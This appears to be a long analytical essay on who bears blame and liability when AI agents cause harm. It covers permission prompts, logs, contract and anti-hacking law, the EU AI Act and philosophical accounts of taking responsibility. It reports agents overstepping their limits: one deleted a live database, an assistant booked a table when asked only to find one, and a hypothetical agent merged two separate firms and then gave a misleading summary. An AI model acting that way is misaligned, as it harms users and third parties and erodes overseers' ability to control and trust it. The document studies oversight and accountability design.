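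None of these experiments tests whether a permission prompt shifts blame to the user. The drone study in *Don't blame me* comes closest, but it concerns how overseers judge themselves, and onlookers may judge them more harshly.

Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that if onlookers treat a click on "Allow" as choosing the method, approval could raise the user's blame towards the level for someone who ordered the hacking. Onlookers might be more lenient if they saw that the prompt was unreadable. A direct test would keep the supplier merge and the loss the same and vary only what the manager received: no prompt, an unreadable command or a plain warning. If people blamed the manager nearly as much after the unreadable command as after the warning, companies could shift blame to users without telling them anything useful.

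The effect of an agent's explanation on blame also needs testing. After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it replied, "I violated every principle I was given". He treats this as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more sceptical. Like the reply Summer Yue got from her agent, this one is weak evidence of what went wrong, but it could still affect who is blamed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. An apology in the first person might therefore reduce the blame on the user, and perhaps on the companies too.

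### Design choices that shift blame

Defaults determine who appears to have taken a risk. If an agent asks before acting unless someone changes the setting, the provider can point to the person who changed it, as Amazon does in its statement about Kiro. If the agent acts without asking by default, the provider made that choice. But a cautious default doesn't settle who is responsible when an employer rewards speed. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and tracked adoption closely. An engineer under that pressure may see the agent's requests for approval mainly as a delay.

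When an agent inherits its user's access, its mistakes become the user's, at least officially. Inherited access can also defeat a rule that requires two people. At AWS, the engineer and the agent counted as one operator, and no independent person reviewed the change. Giving an agent its own identity and narrower permissions would make it clear who had done what, and could trigger a second approval even when the user didn't need one.

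Amazon's new peer review may fill that gap, although The Stack notes that the company hasn't specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents. A reviewer with two minutes to read a list of commands would do little to prevent harm but could still be blamed for it.

A warning can inform people of a risk or just assign them responsibility. Kiro's *Security considerations* does both. It warns that a request to "clean up old files" might delete important configuration files, and advises users never to switch off confirmations in production. Someone who ignores that advice has a poor excuse if harm follows. The same page adds, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro", which shows that Amazon wants users to take the blame but doesn't help them prevent harm.

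The timing of a warning also matters. Railway's documentation did state that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane says this was buried, and a warning there couldn't have interrupted the agent anyway. A notice on the screen where PocketOS created the token, such as "This key can delete your live database", would have reached someone who could still choose a different key or store this one more safely.

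**The wording of prompts** affects what an approval can fairly imply. A prompt in Kiro's command-line version lets users allow an action, refuse it, or trust the tool for the rest of the session. A user who chooses to trust the command tool in order to get past a harmless request has also approved commands that the agent hasn't written yet. If one of those commands deletes a database, the user permitted it in a sense, but without having seen anything about a database.

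Crane proposes that people confirm destructive actions by typing the volume's name, or by text message or email, so that an agent can't confirm for them. This would guarantee that a person was involved, but not that they understood what they were approving, because someone can type a volume's name without knowing what is stored on it. A confirmation message such as "Delete the live customer database and its backups?" would make it much fairer to blame the person who agreed.

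**What is logged** limits what anyone can find out later. Railway's software responded to the agent as it would have to an ordinary script, and a log that stores only the token wouldn't show which of the two made the request. People can also edit the record. In March 2026, after a series of failures on Amazon's retail website, an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting about the failures, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, citing the Financial Times.

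Amazon's public explanations also varied. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) quotes another statement, in which Amazon said the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its own systems had let a user error spread further than it should have. The two statements may describe the same event, but only the first mentions the agent.

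A fairer log would record whether the agent or a person started each action, whose permissions it used, who approved it and the exact words the approver saw on screen. After the supplier merge, the entry "Approved by office manager" alone would lead the electricians to blame the manager. If the log also included the text of the prompt, they could see that the manager had agreed only to change a display name.

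## What the law asks of the person behind the agent

A court can award the electricians their money without finding anyone at fault for the merge. Some legal rules hold people to what an agent did even if nobody saw it. Under others, a click or an approval binds a person only if they had a fair chance to see on the screen what they were agreeing to.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

In 2026 the investor Jason Yeh asked an AI assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, which left him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) recounts the case from a Forbes report.

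In most of the United States, Yeh may well owe the restaurant that money. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act calls a program that acts without a person's review an "electronic agent". Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract for their parties "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms, according to the Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*. An electronic agent can also make a contract with a person.

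Contracts normally require some intention to make them. Under the Act's official comments, that intention comes from how people program and use the machine. One example is a car maker's computer that orders parts when incoming data falls within preset limits. A person chose those limits, even though nobody reviews each order. Yeh set only one limit, the word "find", and Instinct went past it. The drafters anticipated this problem, writing that programs might one day devise their own instructions, and left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

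Yeh could therefore argue that the booking was never his act. The restaurant could reply that it had no way of knowing what he had told his assistant, and that under section 9 of the Act, what a person's electronic agent does counts as that person's own action. The restaurant probably has the better argument. Yeh's real complaint is against the company that makes Instinct, whose terms may limit what he can recover.

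Section 14 removes only the objection that no human reviewed the contract. A party can still challenge it for fraud, mistake or grossly unfair terms. New York has no version of section 14, but the federal E-SIGN Act upholds contracts that electronic agents make if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

### Blaming the AI's autonomy

A company might try to avoid paying for a harm by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Air Canada made a similar argument after its website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount once he had travelled. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him.

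California has since ruled out this type of defence by statute. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Vogel is right that the law prevents companies from using that argument to avoid civil liability, but the law doesn't make them liable. The injured person still has to prove a case. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or show that somebody else was at fault.

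AB 316 therefore deals with only half of the responsibility gap. A business can't avoid responsibility by saying it didn't control the agent's choice, but it can still argue that none of its staff could have known what the agent was about to do. An unreadable prompt would be good evidence of that.

### When the design of a page decides

Netscape offered a free program called SmartDownload. Visitors got it by clicking a "Download" button, and would see a reference to the licence terms only if they scrolled further down the page. Some of them sued, alleging that the program secretly reported on their downloads. Netscape replied that the licence required them to go to arbitration instead of court. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that the click didn't bind them to the licence, because a reasonably prudent user wouldn't have known the terms were there.

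*Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022) concerned websites that offered rewards such as gift cards. A line in tiny grey type, near a large, bright button for continuing to the next page, said that the user agreed to the terms and conditions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that users who hadn't read the terms weren't bound by them. To bind such users, a site has to give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the user has to do something that unambiguously shows agreement. The grey line was not conspicuous enough, and pressing the button didn't show agreement because the sites hadn't told users that pressing it meant accepting the terms. The court applied the same test in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* in 2025 and again refused to hold a customer to terms in a sign-up process.

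These cases protect people who couldn't reasonably have noticed the terms, but not people who saw the terms and didn't understand them, since courts generally hold people to contracts they had a fair chance to read. This makes the cases awkward to apply to permission prompts, because a user may see a raw command in large type in the middle of the screen and still not understand it.

A court could still conclude that such a prompt gives no useful notice. The manager can't tell from "change display name" that two firms' accounts are about to become one, just as the users in *Berman* couldn't tell from "Continue" that they were agreeing to arbitration. This is an argument by analogy, because the cases are about contract terms, not approvals of single actions. But it seems fair, since in both situations the company that wants to rely on the click also designed the screen.

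The law is also unclear about notices that only an agent sees. The test in *Specht* and *Berman* is what a reasonable person would have noticed. If Instinct went through a page that displayed the cancellation fee in bold, the restaurant did all it could to warn a human reader, and section 14 allows contracts whose terms no human saw. Yeh would then have less protection than someone who had booked the table by hand and overlooked the fee in a line of grey type.

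### Mistakes made with someone else's system

Under Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, whether a customer is bound by a mistaken order can also depend on the design of the interface. Suppose a customer types 1,000 into a seller's automated order form when they meant 100. If the form gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error, they can cancel the order. To do so, they must promptly tell the seller about the error, return or destroy the goods as the seller reasonably instructs, and not have benefited from them. The seller can't remove this right by contract.

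The official comments explain that the rule gives businesses a reason to build safeguards, such as a confirmation screen that repeats the order. If the seller shows one, the customer loses this right and has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

This covers only an individual's mistake in dealing with somebody else's machine, so it doesn't help people whose own machine makes the error. A customer who types 100 and whose own agent orders 1,000 usually has to rely on the law of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US case law that courts often follow, a person bears the risk of a mistake if they knew their knowledge of the facts was limited but treated it as enough. A seller could use this against someone who lets an agent shop for them knowing that they can't follow what it does.

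### Approving an act afterwards

People can also be bound by an act they never authorised if they approve it later. Lawyers call this ratification. Under section 4.06 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a ratification doesn't bind someone who didn't realise they were missing material facts.

Under the second half of that rule, a person who knows that they don't have all the facts, and approves anyway, can be bound. Under the commentary, a court may infer that someone made this choice if they knew enough that a reasonable person would have investigated.

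Suppose the agent writes to a supplier in the business's name and agrees to pay within seven days instead of thirty. It reports, "Updated details for 3 suppliers", and the manager types "Great, thanks." The manager hasn't ratified the new payment terms, because nothing suggested there were any. If the report had been "Agreed new terms with 3 suppliers" and the manager had thanked the agent without reading them, the supplier would have a good argument that the business had accepted the terms, whatever they were.

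However, ratification may never come up, because the same Restatement treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. If the agent is a tool, its email is the business's own, and the supplier doesn't need anyone's approval afterwards. If courts came to treat AI agents more like employees, the email would bind the business only if the agent had authority, the business had led the supplier to believe it did, or someone ratified the deal.

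The dispute over whether an AI agent is a tool or something more like an employee could determine whether it matters what the manager knew. US law mostly treats agents as tools. This view is simpler and gives the least weight to what the user could see.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates what overseers must be able to see and do before anything goes wrong. Article 14 concerns the design of "high-risk" AI systems and so falls mainly on providers. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

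- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. In the manager's office, the deployer would be the business, not the manager.

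Together, the two articles come close to Sterz and colleagues' conditions for effective oversight, at least those about power and understanding. One difficulty is that the duties belong to particular roles, while an agent may combine a model, a harness and tools from several companies. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* points out that a supervisor may see only the final output, and that another company may control the logs the supervisor needs.

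Neither article applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since July 27, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for the whole part of the Act that contains both articles. For AI systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the articles will apply starting in 2028.

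An agent that tidies a supplier list isn't covered by Annex III, so the manager's employer wouldn't have these duties even in 2028. An agent that screened job applicants for the same business generally would be covered. For that agent, an unreadable prompt would be evidence that the provider had designed the system badly. Putting someone who can't read commands in charge of it would be the employer's breach, so blaming "user error" would raise the question of why the employer chose that user.

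### When the user agrees and the platform refuses

A user's permission may not be enough if the agent works on somebody else's website. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in assistant that can shop on Amazon when the user asks. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop its agents from "covertly" entering Amazon's store. Perplexity had declined to make the assistant identify itself, a step that would have let Amazon block it.

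Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the Ninth Circuit had already held in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) that a platform could revoke another company's access even when users had willingly given that company their passwords. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep Comet's assistant off Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Perplexity needed Amazon's authorisation even if users had agreed.

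The order never took effect, and on August 4 the Ninth Circuit set it aside. The court's reasoning depended on how Comet works. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon, not Perplexity.

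The judges found that Perplexity hadn't entered Amazon's computers at all, so they didn't need to decide whether the user's permission would have been enough despite Amazon's refusal. They also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its provider's servers and contacts Amazon from there, even if the user typed the same request and saw the same screen.

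The ruling could also leave users more exposed to legal claims. If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may be the one who breaks its rules. The court cited the risk of making users into criminals as a reason to read the statute narrowly, but a footnote preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

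On September 10 the Ninth Circuit refused Amazon's request for the full court to rehear the case, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On September 21 it filed an amended complaint that accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had just blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed".

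Contract claims can succeed where anti-hacking claims fail. The company hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public data from LinkedIn was probably not hacking. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

The look of Amazon's sign-up page partly determines whether its customers agreed to its conditions, as in *Berman*. The pop-up strengthens Amazon's position against anyone who reads it and continues, because they can no longer say they had no notice. A user's permission can, for now, keep a provider with Comet's design from being liable for hacking, but it doesn't give the user a right to send an agent where the site's owner has validly refused it.

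Banks are taking the same position as Amazon. Vogel reports that Schwab is blocking unauthorised agents and that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive won't let unvetted ones in. If the manager gives an outside agent the business's bank login, the bank could also refuse the agent access.

### The supplier merge under each interface

The business still owes the electricians under all three interfaces, whatever the manager knew, because paying the cleaners by mistake doesn't settle that debt. The business is usually legally entitled to get the money back from the cleaners unless they have innocently changed their position, for example by spending it in reliance on the payment. The manager is unlikely to have to pay the electricians personally, because the contract is with the business.

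Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act doesn't apply to the merge itself, because the Act covers dealings between two or more parties and the merge is an edit to the business's own records. Section 14 would apply if the agent had also agreed to new payment terms with a supplier.

What the manager saw matters more when the business tries to recover its loss from the software company. Their contract applies first, and it may cap what the software company owes or make the business responsible for everything the agent does. If the contract doesn't settle who bears the loss, the evidence each side can use depends on which of the three interfaces the manager saw.

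**A prompt for every command.** The company will say that the manager approved the merge. If the prompt offered to change a display name, this argument is weak, because the wording concealed what the change would do and the manager had no reason to think anything was missing. If the prompt showed a raw command, the company can also say that the manager knew they couldn't read it and pressed "Allow" anyway. The less readable prompt may therefore help the company more, at least under rules that penalise people for knowingly relying on incomplete information. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the company had any reason to expect an office manager to understand the command.

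**One approval for a plan** gives the company its best defence. The manager read in plain English that the agent would match suppliers by name, and could have changed the method, so the business would struggle to claim that nobody told it. It can still argue that the manager approved a method without seeing the Calder pair, and that a well-designed product would have listed the pairs before merging them. If the business had a negligence claim, a court might divide the loss between the business and the company according to their shares of fault.

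**A goal with automatic checks.** The company can't point to an approval of the merge, only to the instruction "Remove the duplicate suppliers", which didn't cover firms that aren't duplicates. If the checker works like the one in Claude Code, the company also decided that the checker wouldn't see the tax numbers. The company would reply that the business chose to let the agent work unwatched. If AB 316 applies, neither side can defend itself by saying that the agent acted autonomously, so they would have to argue about each other's choices.

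The agent's closing summary, "I found and merged 14 duplicate suppliers", wouldn't change much. Even if courts applied the ratification rule to software, a manager who thanked the agent wouldn't have ratified the merge of two separate firms, because they didn't know about it and had no reason to suspect it. The case would be different if the summary had ended "two pairs have different tax numbers", because the manager would then have had reason to suspect a mistake.

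The electricians would find it harder to recover the money directly from the software company. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that US product liability is usually strict, meaning that the manufacturer of a defective product can owe compensation even if it was careful. But it mainly covers injuries and damaged property, not losses like an unpaid invoice. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends no-fault liability to software that reaches the market after December 9, 2026. It compensates individuals for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost personal data, so it wouldn't help a firm of electricians recover a missing payment.

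### Is it fair to make people pay for what they couldn't see?

The business has to pay the electricians even if everybody in the office was careful. Some people find rules like this unfair because they treat careful and careless people alike, and because nobody can take precautions against a danger they can't recognise. Providers have a similar complaint. Gabison and Xian note that providers can't anticipate how people will use their agents, so strict liability exposes them to risks they can't quantify.

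But if the business doesn't bear the loss, the electricians must, and they knew even less about the agent and had no way to stop it. An order to pay a debt isn't a finding of blame, so the unfairness argument is much stronger against punishment than against compensation.

Another argument for strict liability, from economists and lawyers, is that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should pay for it. Gabison and Xian apply this idea to agents and point out that users may be unable to spot a defect or fix one they find.

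Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose one merge in 1,000 is mistaken and each mistake costs $3,000. The expected loss per merge is:

0.001 × $3,000 = $3

If the manager needs ten minutes to work out what a raw command does, and their time costs $30 an hour, each check costs $5. Under a standard test set out by the American judge Learned Hand in 1947, skipping a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the loss it could be expected to prevent. This check costs more than that loss, so the manager isn't negligent for skipping it, and the mistakes continue.

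If the prompt showed both firms' tax numbers, the check would take 20 seconds and cost about 17 cents, so it would be well worth doing. Only the software company can make the check that cheap. If the office bears every loss, it pays $3 per merge on average and can do little except stop using the agent. If the company bears the losses, it has a reason to improve the prompt, and no customer has to prove that the company was at fault. A rule that excused everyone who couldn't understand the agent would reward companies for keeping their products hard to understand.

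According to the Coase theorem in economics, people who can bargain easily will agree on the most efficient precaution, whoever the law first holds liable. Gabison and Xian accordingly want providers and users to divide the risk by contract once legislators and courts have clarified their rights. This could work for a bank that buys agents for thousands of staff, but a small office can usually only accept or reject standard terms.

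If providers paid for every loss, users would have less reason to write careful instructions or read the agent's plans. The provider also can't know that this particular office deals with two firms called Calder. The manager can avoid confusing them more easily than anyone else, provided the software shows both.

It seems sensible to compensate outsiders like the electricians whatever anyone knew, then divide the cost between the user, the deployer and the provider according to what each could see and change. The division would depend on the prompt, the plan and the log, so a company that wanted its customer to bear the loss would have to show that it had given the customer a real chance to prevent it.

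Punishment should require more. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents cause damage, but only if the developer or operator was reckless. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. That wouldn't describe a manager who thought they were correcting a supplier's name.

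## Taking responsibility for what one could not see

Chief executives and government ministers often "take full responsibility" for things they neither did nor knew about. Sometimes they only want to end the questioning. But if such words can change what the speaker owes other people, the office manager could become responsible for the supplier merge by choosing to be, even though they couldn't read the command when they pressed "Allow". The electricians would then have someone to turn to.

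### A blank cheque for blame

Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame anyone when a fully autonomous weapon chooses to attack the wrong people. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, reply that before an army deploys such weapons, a general or president could volunteer to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility, because it is clear who will be held responsible but not how much blame or punishment they will face.

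This agreement can make the commander responsible for the deaths even if nothing the commander did caused them. Champagne and Tonkens point out that people often create links by agreement, as when speakers use the word "chair" for chairs. They admit that blaming someone without a causal link resembles scapegoating, but think informed and unforced consent makes it fair. Commanders would accept the blame as a condition of high office, in exchange for its prestige. They would also get the credit when the weapons behaved well. Champagne and Tonkens compare this to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for the officers' conduct as part of the job.

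The proposal is also useful if nobody will sign, because that is a good reason not to deploy the weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, who don't endorse such weapons, suggest asking serving officers whether they would sign. A business could similarly ask its owner to sign the statement "I accept blame for anything this agent does to our suppliers' records". If the owner hesitates, the staff learn how far the owner trusts the agent.

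This works only if the person who accepts responsibility could also have kept the agent out of use. Amazon's warning that users are responsible for everything Kiro does makes them accept, on terms Amazon wrote, responsibility for actions they can't foresee. An engineer whose employer expects them to use Kiro can't keep it out of use, and Amazon, which could, has accepted none of the responsibility.

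### Why people can't volunteer for blame

Kiener objected to this proposal in 2022, arguing that volunteering for blame is either ineffective or redundant. Suppose a commander takes every reasonable precaution and the weapon kills civilians anyway. The commander isn't at fault, so blame doesn't fit, and volunteering for it doesn't make it fit, just as people don't become worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. If the commander skipped the safety tests, blame does fit, but it would have fitted even if the commander hadn't volunteered for it.

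This dilemma depends on the premise that blame implies fault. Kiener defends the premise by going through the main theories of blame. If blame is a negative moral judgement, there must be something to judge. If it is resentment or anger, it is misplaced when the person did nothing wrong. T. M. Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to change one's relationship with them because they have damaged it, which also requires them to have done something. Punishment implies fault too, because it expresses blame.

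Champagne and Tonkens could point out that the law sometimes holds people liable without fault. Kiener replies that such rules suit minor offences better than the killing of civilians. He also argues that if commanders must accept this responsibility to get the job, they have little control over a burden they can't foresee. If they are free to refuse it, there may be nobody to blame, which was the original problem.

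The case of the ship's captain fits Kiener's view quite well, though it may seem to be a counterexample. When a captain "takes the blame" for a junior officer's mistake, people expect the captain to face the inquiry, explain what happened and perhaps resign, but they don't usually conclude that the captain made the mistake. Champagne and Tonkens also appeal to medical consent. A patient who accepts the risks of an operation may give up some right to complain, but nobody thinks an injury is her fault. In both cases, agreeing in advance changes what people owe or can claim without changing what they deserve.

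So the manager can't settle who is to blame by writing "Blame me" to the electricians. Whether the manager deserves blame depends on what they did and knew, such as whether they had already seen the agent damage a supplier's record.

### Making oneself answerable

Kiener keeps the idea that people can take responsibility by saying so, but he replaces blame with answerability. In *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence* (2025), he describes taking responsibility as a "normative power", an ability to change what one owes just by communicating the intention to do so, as in promising. Someone who uses this power comes to owe the people harmed an explanation, and perhaps also an apology, some follow-up and steps to prevent a repeat. They can use it before or after a harm, whereas Champagne and Tonkens' commander has to sign in advance.

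Kiener uses David Owens's theory of promises to show how words could create such a duty. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport, you gain control over what your friend has to do, because you can insist on the lift or release them from the promise. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in having this kind of control and others have an interest in being able to give it to them.

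Kiener sees a similar interest in people who suffer harm. The electricians want to find out what happened to their money, but they also want somebody to owe them that explanation. If somebody does, the loss is a matter between people, not just a glitch to report to an insurer, and the electricians can decide whether to insist on an explanation or drop it. If there is a responsibility gap, nobody owes them an explanation unless someone can take on the duty to give one. Kiener concludes that the power to take on this duty exists for the same reason as the power to promise.

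One could object that a power doesn't exist just because it would be useful. Debtors would benefit if a kind neighbour could cancel their bank loans by announcing it, but the neighbour can't. Kiener's second argument helps here. Kiener uses Scanlon's moral theory to ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that gave people the power. The bank could reasonably reject the neighbour's power because it would lose its money. It is hard to see who could object to the manager's offer to answer to the electricians, because it burdens only the manager.

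Kiener limits the power to people involved in making or using the AI system. If the office's landlord wrote to take responsibility for the merge, the electricians would be baffled, and might suspect the landlord of trying to distract them from whoever should answer for it. An offer is worth more from someone who was close to the harm or contributed a lot to it. The manager was close to the merge, but an engineer who designed the agent to match suppliers by name may have contributed more.

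Because taking responsibility is usually optional, the gap may stay open. Kiener thinks people can have a duty to take responsibility when the harm is severe and nobody else could do so meaningfully. He also returns to Champagne and Tonkens' idea of making taking responsibility a condition of a role. This is easier to justify for answerability than for blame, because the person agrees only to explain themselves, not to be punished. An employer could require whoever switches on an agent to answer to suppliers for what the agent does to the suppliers' accounts.

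### The driver and the vase

Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own, feels what Williams called agent-regret, which is sorrow combined with the wish that one's own action had not contributed to the harm. Kiener's *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) treats the case as a paradox made up of three plausible claims that can't all be true. Three claims that conflict in this way are that the driver owes the family something a passer-by doesn't, that he did nothing wrong, and that people owe this kind of thing only for what they did wrong. Kiener's solution is a form of answerability that doesn't require fault.

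In *The Moral of Moral Luck*, Wolf (2001) changes the example to two drivers who are both slightly at fault because they put off a brake inspection, raising the risk of an accident by ten percent. A child runs in front of one truck and dies, while the other driver gets home safely. Wolf thinks the drivers deserve equal blame because they were equally careless. But it would be disturbing if the lucky driver had nightmares and felt he had to help the family. It would be appalling if the unlucky one merely remarked, truthfully, that thousands of people neglect their brakes and he was no worse than they were.

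Wolf says that a driver who reacted like that would lack a virtue that has no name, a willingness to accept the consequences of one's actions as one's own, beyond the responsibility an impartial observer would assign. People show it when they offer to pay for a vase they broke, even if it isn't clear they were at fault. This is partly generosity, but the same offer from a bystander would be generous too, yet it would seem odd. Wolf adds that people affect one another by accident as well as on purpose, and that those who care only about what they intended cut themselves off from others. Still, taking on more responsibility isn't always better.

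Suppose two managers in different offices approve the same unreadable command. In one office the two entries are duplicates, and in the other they are the two Calders. The managers are equally at fault, if they are at fault at all, but only the second has to write to a firm of electricians. It would be accurate to tell the firm that everyone clicks Allow, but it would be a poor response.

Wolf and Kiener differ on whether the electricians can demand that letter. Wolf describes a virtue, so a manager who never wrote might be cold without violating anyone's rights. Kiener thinks the victims have a right to an answer, and that if the driver dismisses the death as bad luck, he disrespects the family and so harms them further. David Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement he made. That is a good reason not to ask the driver to justify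 hitting the child, since he had no reason for doing it, but a weaker reason for refusing to tell the family what happened. The electricians have a stronger claim than a stranger, because the business had agreed to pay them.

### Whether the declaration does anything

Kiener rejects the objection that the victims' interests, if they matter so much, might create the duty by themselves and make the declaration unnecessary. Kiener's reason is that wanting someone to have an obligation doesn't give them one. Your neighbour may want you to be obliged to paint his house, but his wanting it doesn't oblige you to.

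The electricians also want the explanation itself, and perhaps anyone who can easily help them should. Kiener accepts this for the sake of argument, but says that a general duty to help doesn't give the electricians a claim against anyone in particular. Such a duty also can't produce an apology, because an apology admits responsibility, and without responsibility "sorry" expresses only regret. Even where a duty already exists, taking responsibility can make it more definite. If a friend who once helped you move now needs your help, you may have to give it anyway, but promising to come still makes a difference.

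The point about apologies is less convincing. Someone who apologises usually admits that they were responsible when the harm happened. A later declaration can make the manager answerable from then on, but it can't change whether they were responsible during the merge. Anyone who takes on the job can sincerely write "I'm sorry this happened, and I'll find out why", but the manager can sincerely write "I'm sorry I did this to you" only if they were already responsible.

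Kiener's later work raises a more serious problem for his own proposal. If the manager's part in the merge already made them answerable, even without fault, a declaration seems to add nothing. Kiener suggests that people who see no gap could treat taking responsibility as a transfer that makes one person the main holder of a responsibility spread thinly across a group. This seems to be the most useful thing a declaration can do in an office. The electricians don't want to track down the owner, the engineers and the designers of the prompt, and "Call me" means they don't have to.

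But the manager's offer to take responsibility shouldn't release the others from theirs. If it did, software companies would have a reason to encourage such offers, and the manager would have agreed to become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Owing an answer without being able to give one

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the person behind an agent first owes an explanation and a justification, and becomes open to blame only if they can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. In its example, a series of students' requests for supervision turn out to have been refused, and the person in charge must then explain the considerations behind the refusals. This order seems fair, but it makes evidence very important. Without good records, others may be unable to tell a careful person from a careless one who claims to have been careful.

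The short answer that Kiener allows might be enough for the manager's first phone call, but the electricians will soon ask which payments went astray, whether the agent has merged other firms, and whether it could happen again. The comparison with promises then counts against the manager, because offering to explain something one has no way to find out about is insincere, just like making a promise one knows one can't keep.

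Shi and DiFranzo examined how much public sources reveal about the means of answering for agents' actions (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026). They reviewed 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, and recorded whether each described certain functions clearly, partially or not at all.

| Function | In the supplier merge | Clear | Partial |
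|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent can edit supplier records | 40 | 15 |
| Traces | A log lists the merge | 37 | 23 |
| Checkpoints | The agent pauses before merging | 6 | 40 |
| Independent checks | A separate checker compares the tax numbers | 4 | 36 |
| Recovery | Someone can separate the accounts or make up the loss | 2 | 38 |
| Challenge | The electricians can dispute the merge and get a review | 1 | 28 |

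The sources described what agents do far more clearly than how anyone could repair or challenge it. The only clear account of how to challenge an action came from general work on designing AI that people can contest, not from a description of a working agent. Many sources mentioned retries, but Shi and DiFranzo didn't count these as recovery because doing a task again may not repair the harm, just as running the merge a second time would still leave the electricians without money.

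These figures don't show how many products lack such safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources that described agents in detail, one person did the main coding, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Researchers also have little reason to explain a complaints procedure in their papers. The other sources showed the same pattern, though there were only 17.

### What records have to preserve, and for whom

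A record that lets an engineer debug the merge may be useless to the electricians. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving people different views of one underlying record, connected by an identifier for the action:

- **The manager** needs to know which changes mattered and which they can still reverse.
- **The people running the software** need the detailed steps and errors, and a warning when something needs attention.
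- **An auditor** needs to know what permissions the agent had, which version of the rules applied, and who approved or overrode what.
- **The electricians** need to know what happened to their account, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to get it corrected.

The electricians can't use any of this unless somebody tells them that an agent was involved. The business must also keep the record long enough, since the complaint may arrive weeks after the merge. But keeping everything and showing it to everyone would expose the cleaners' bank details to the electricians, who have no right to see them.

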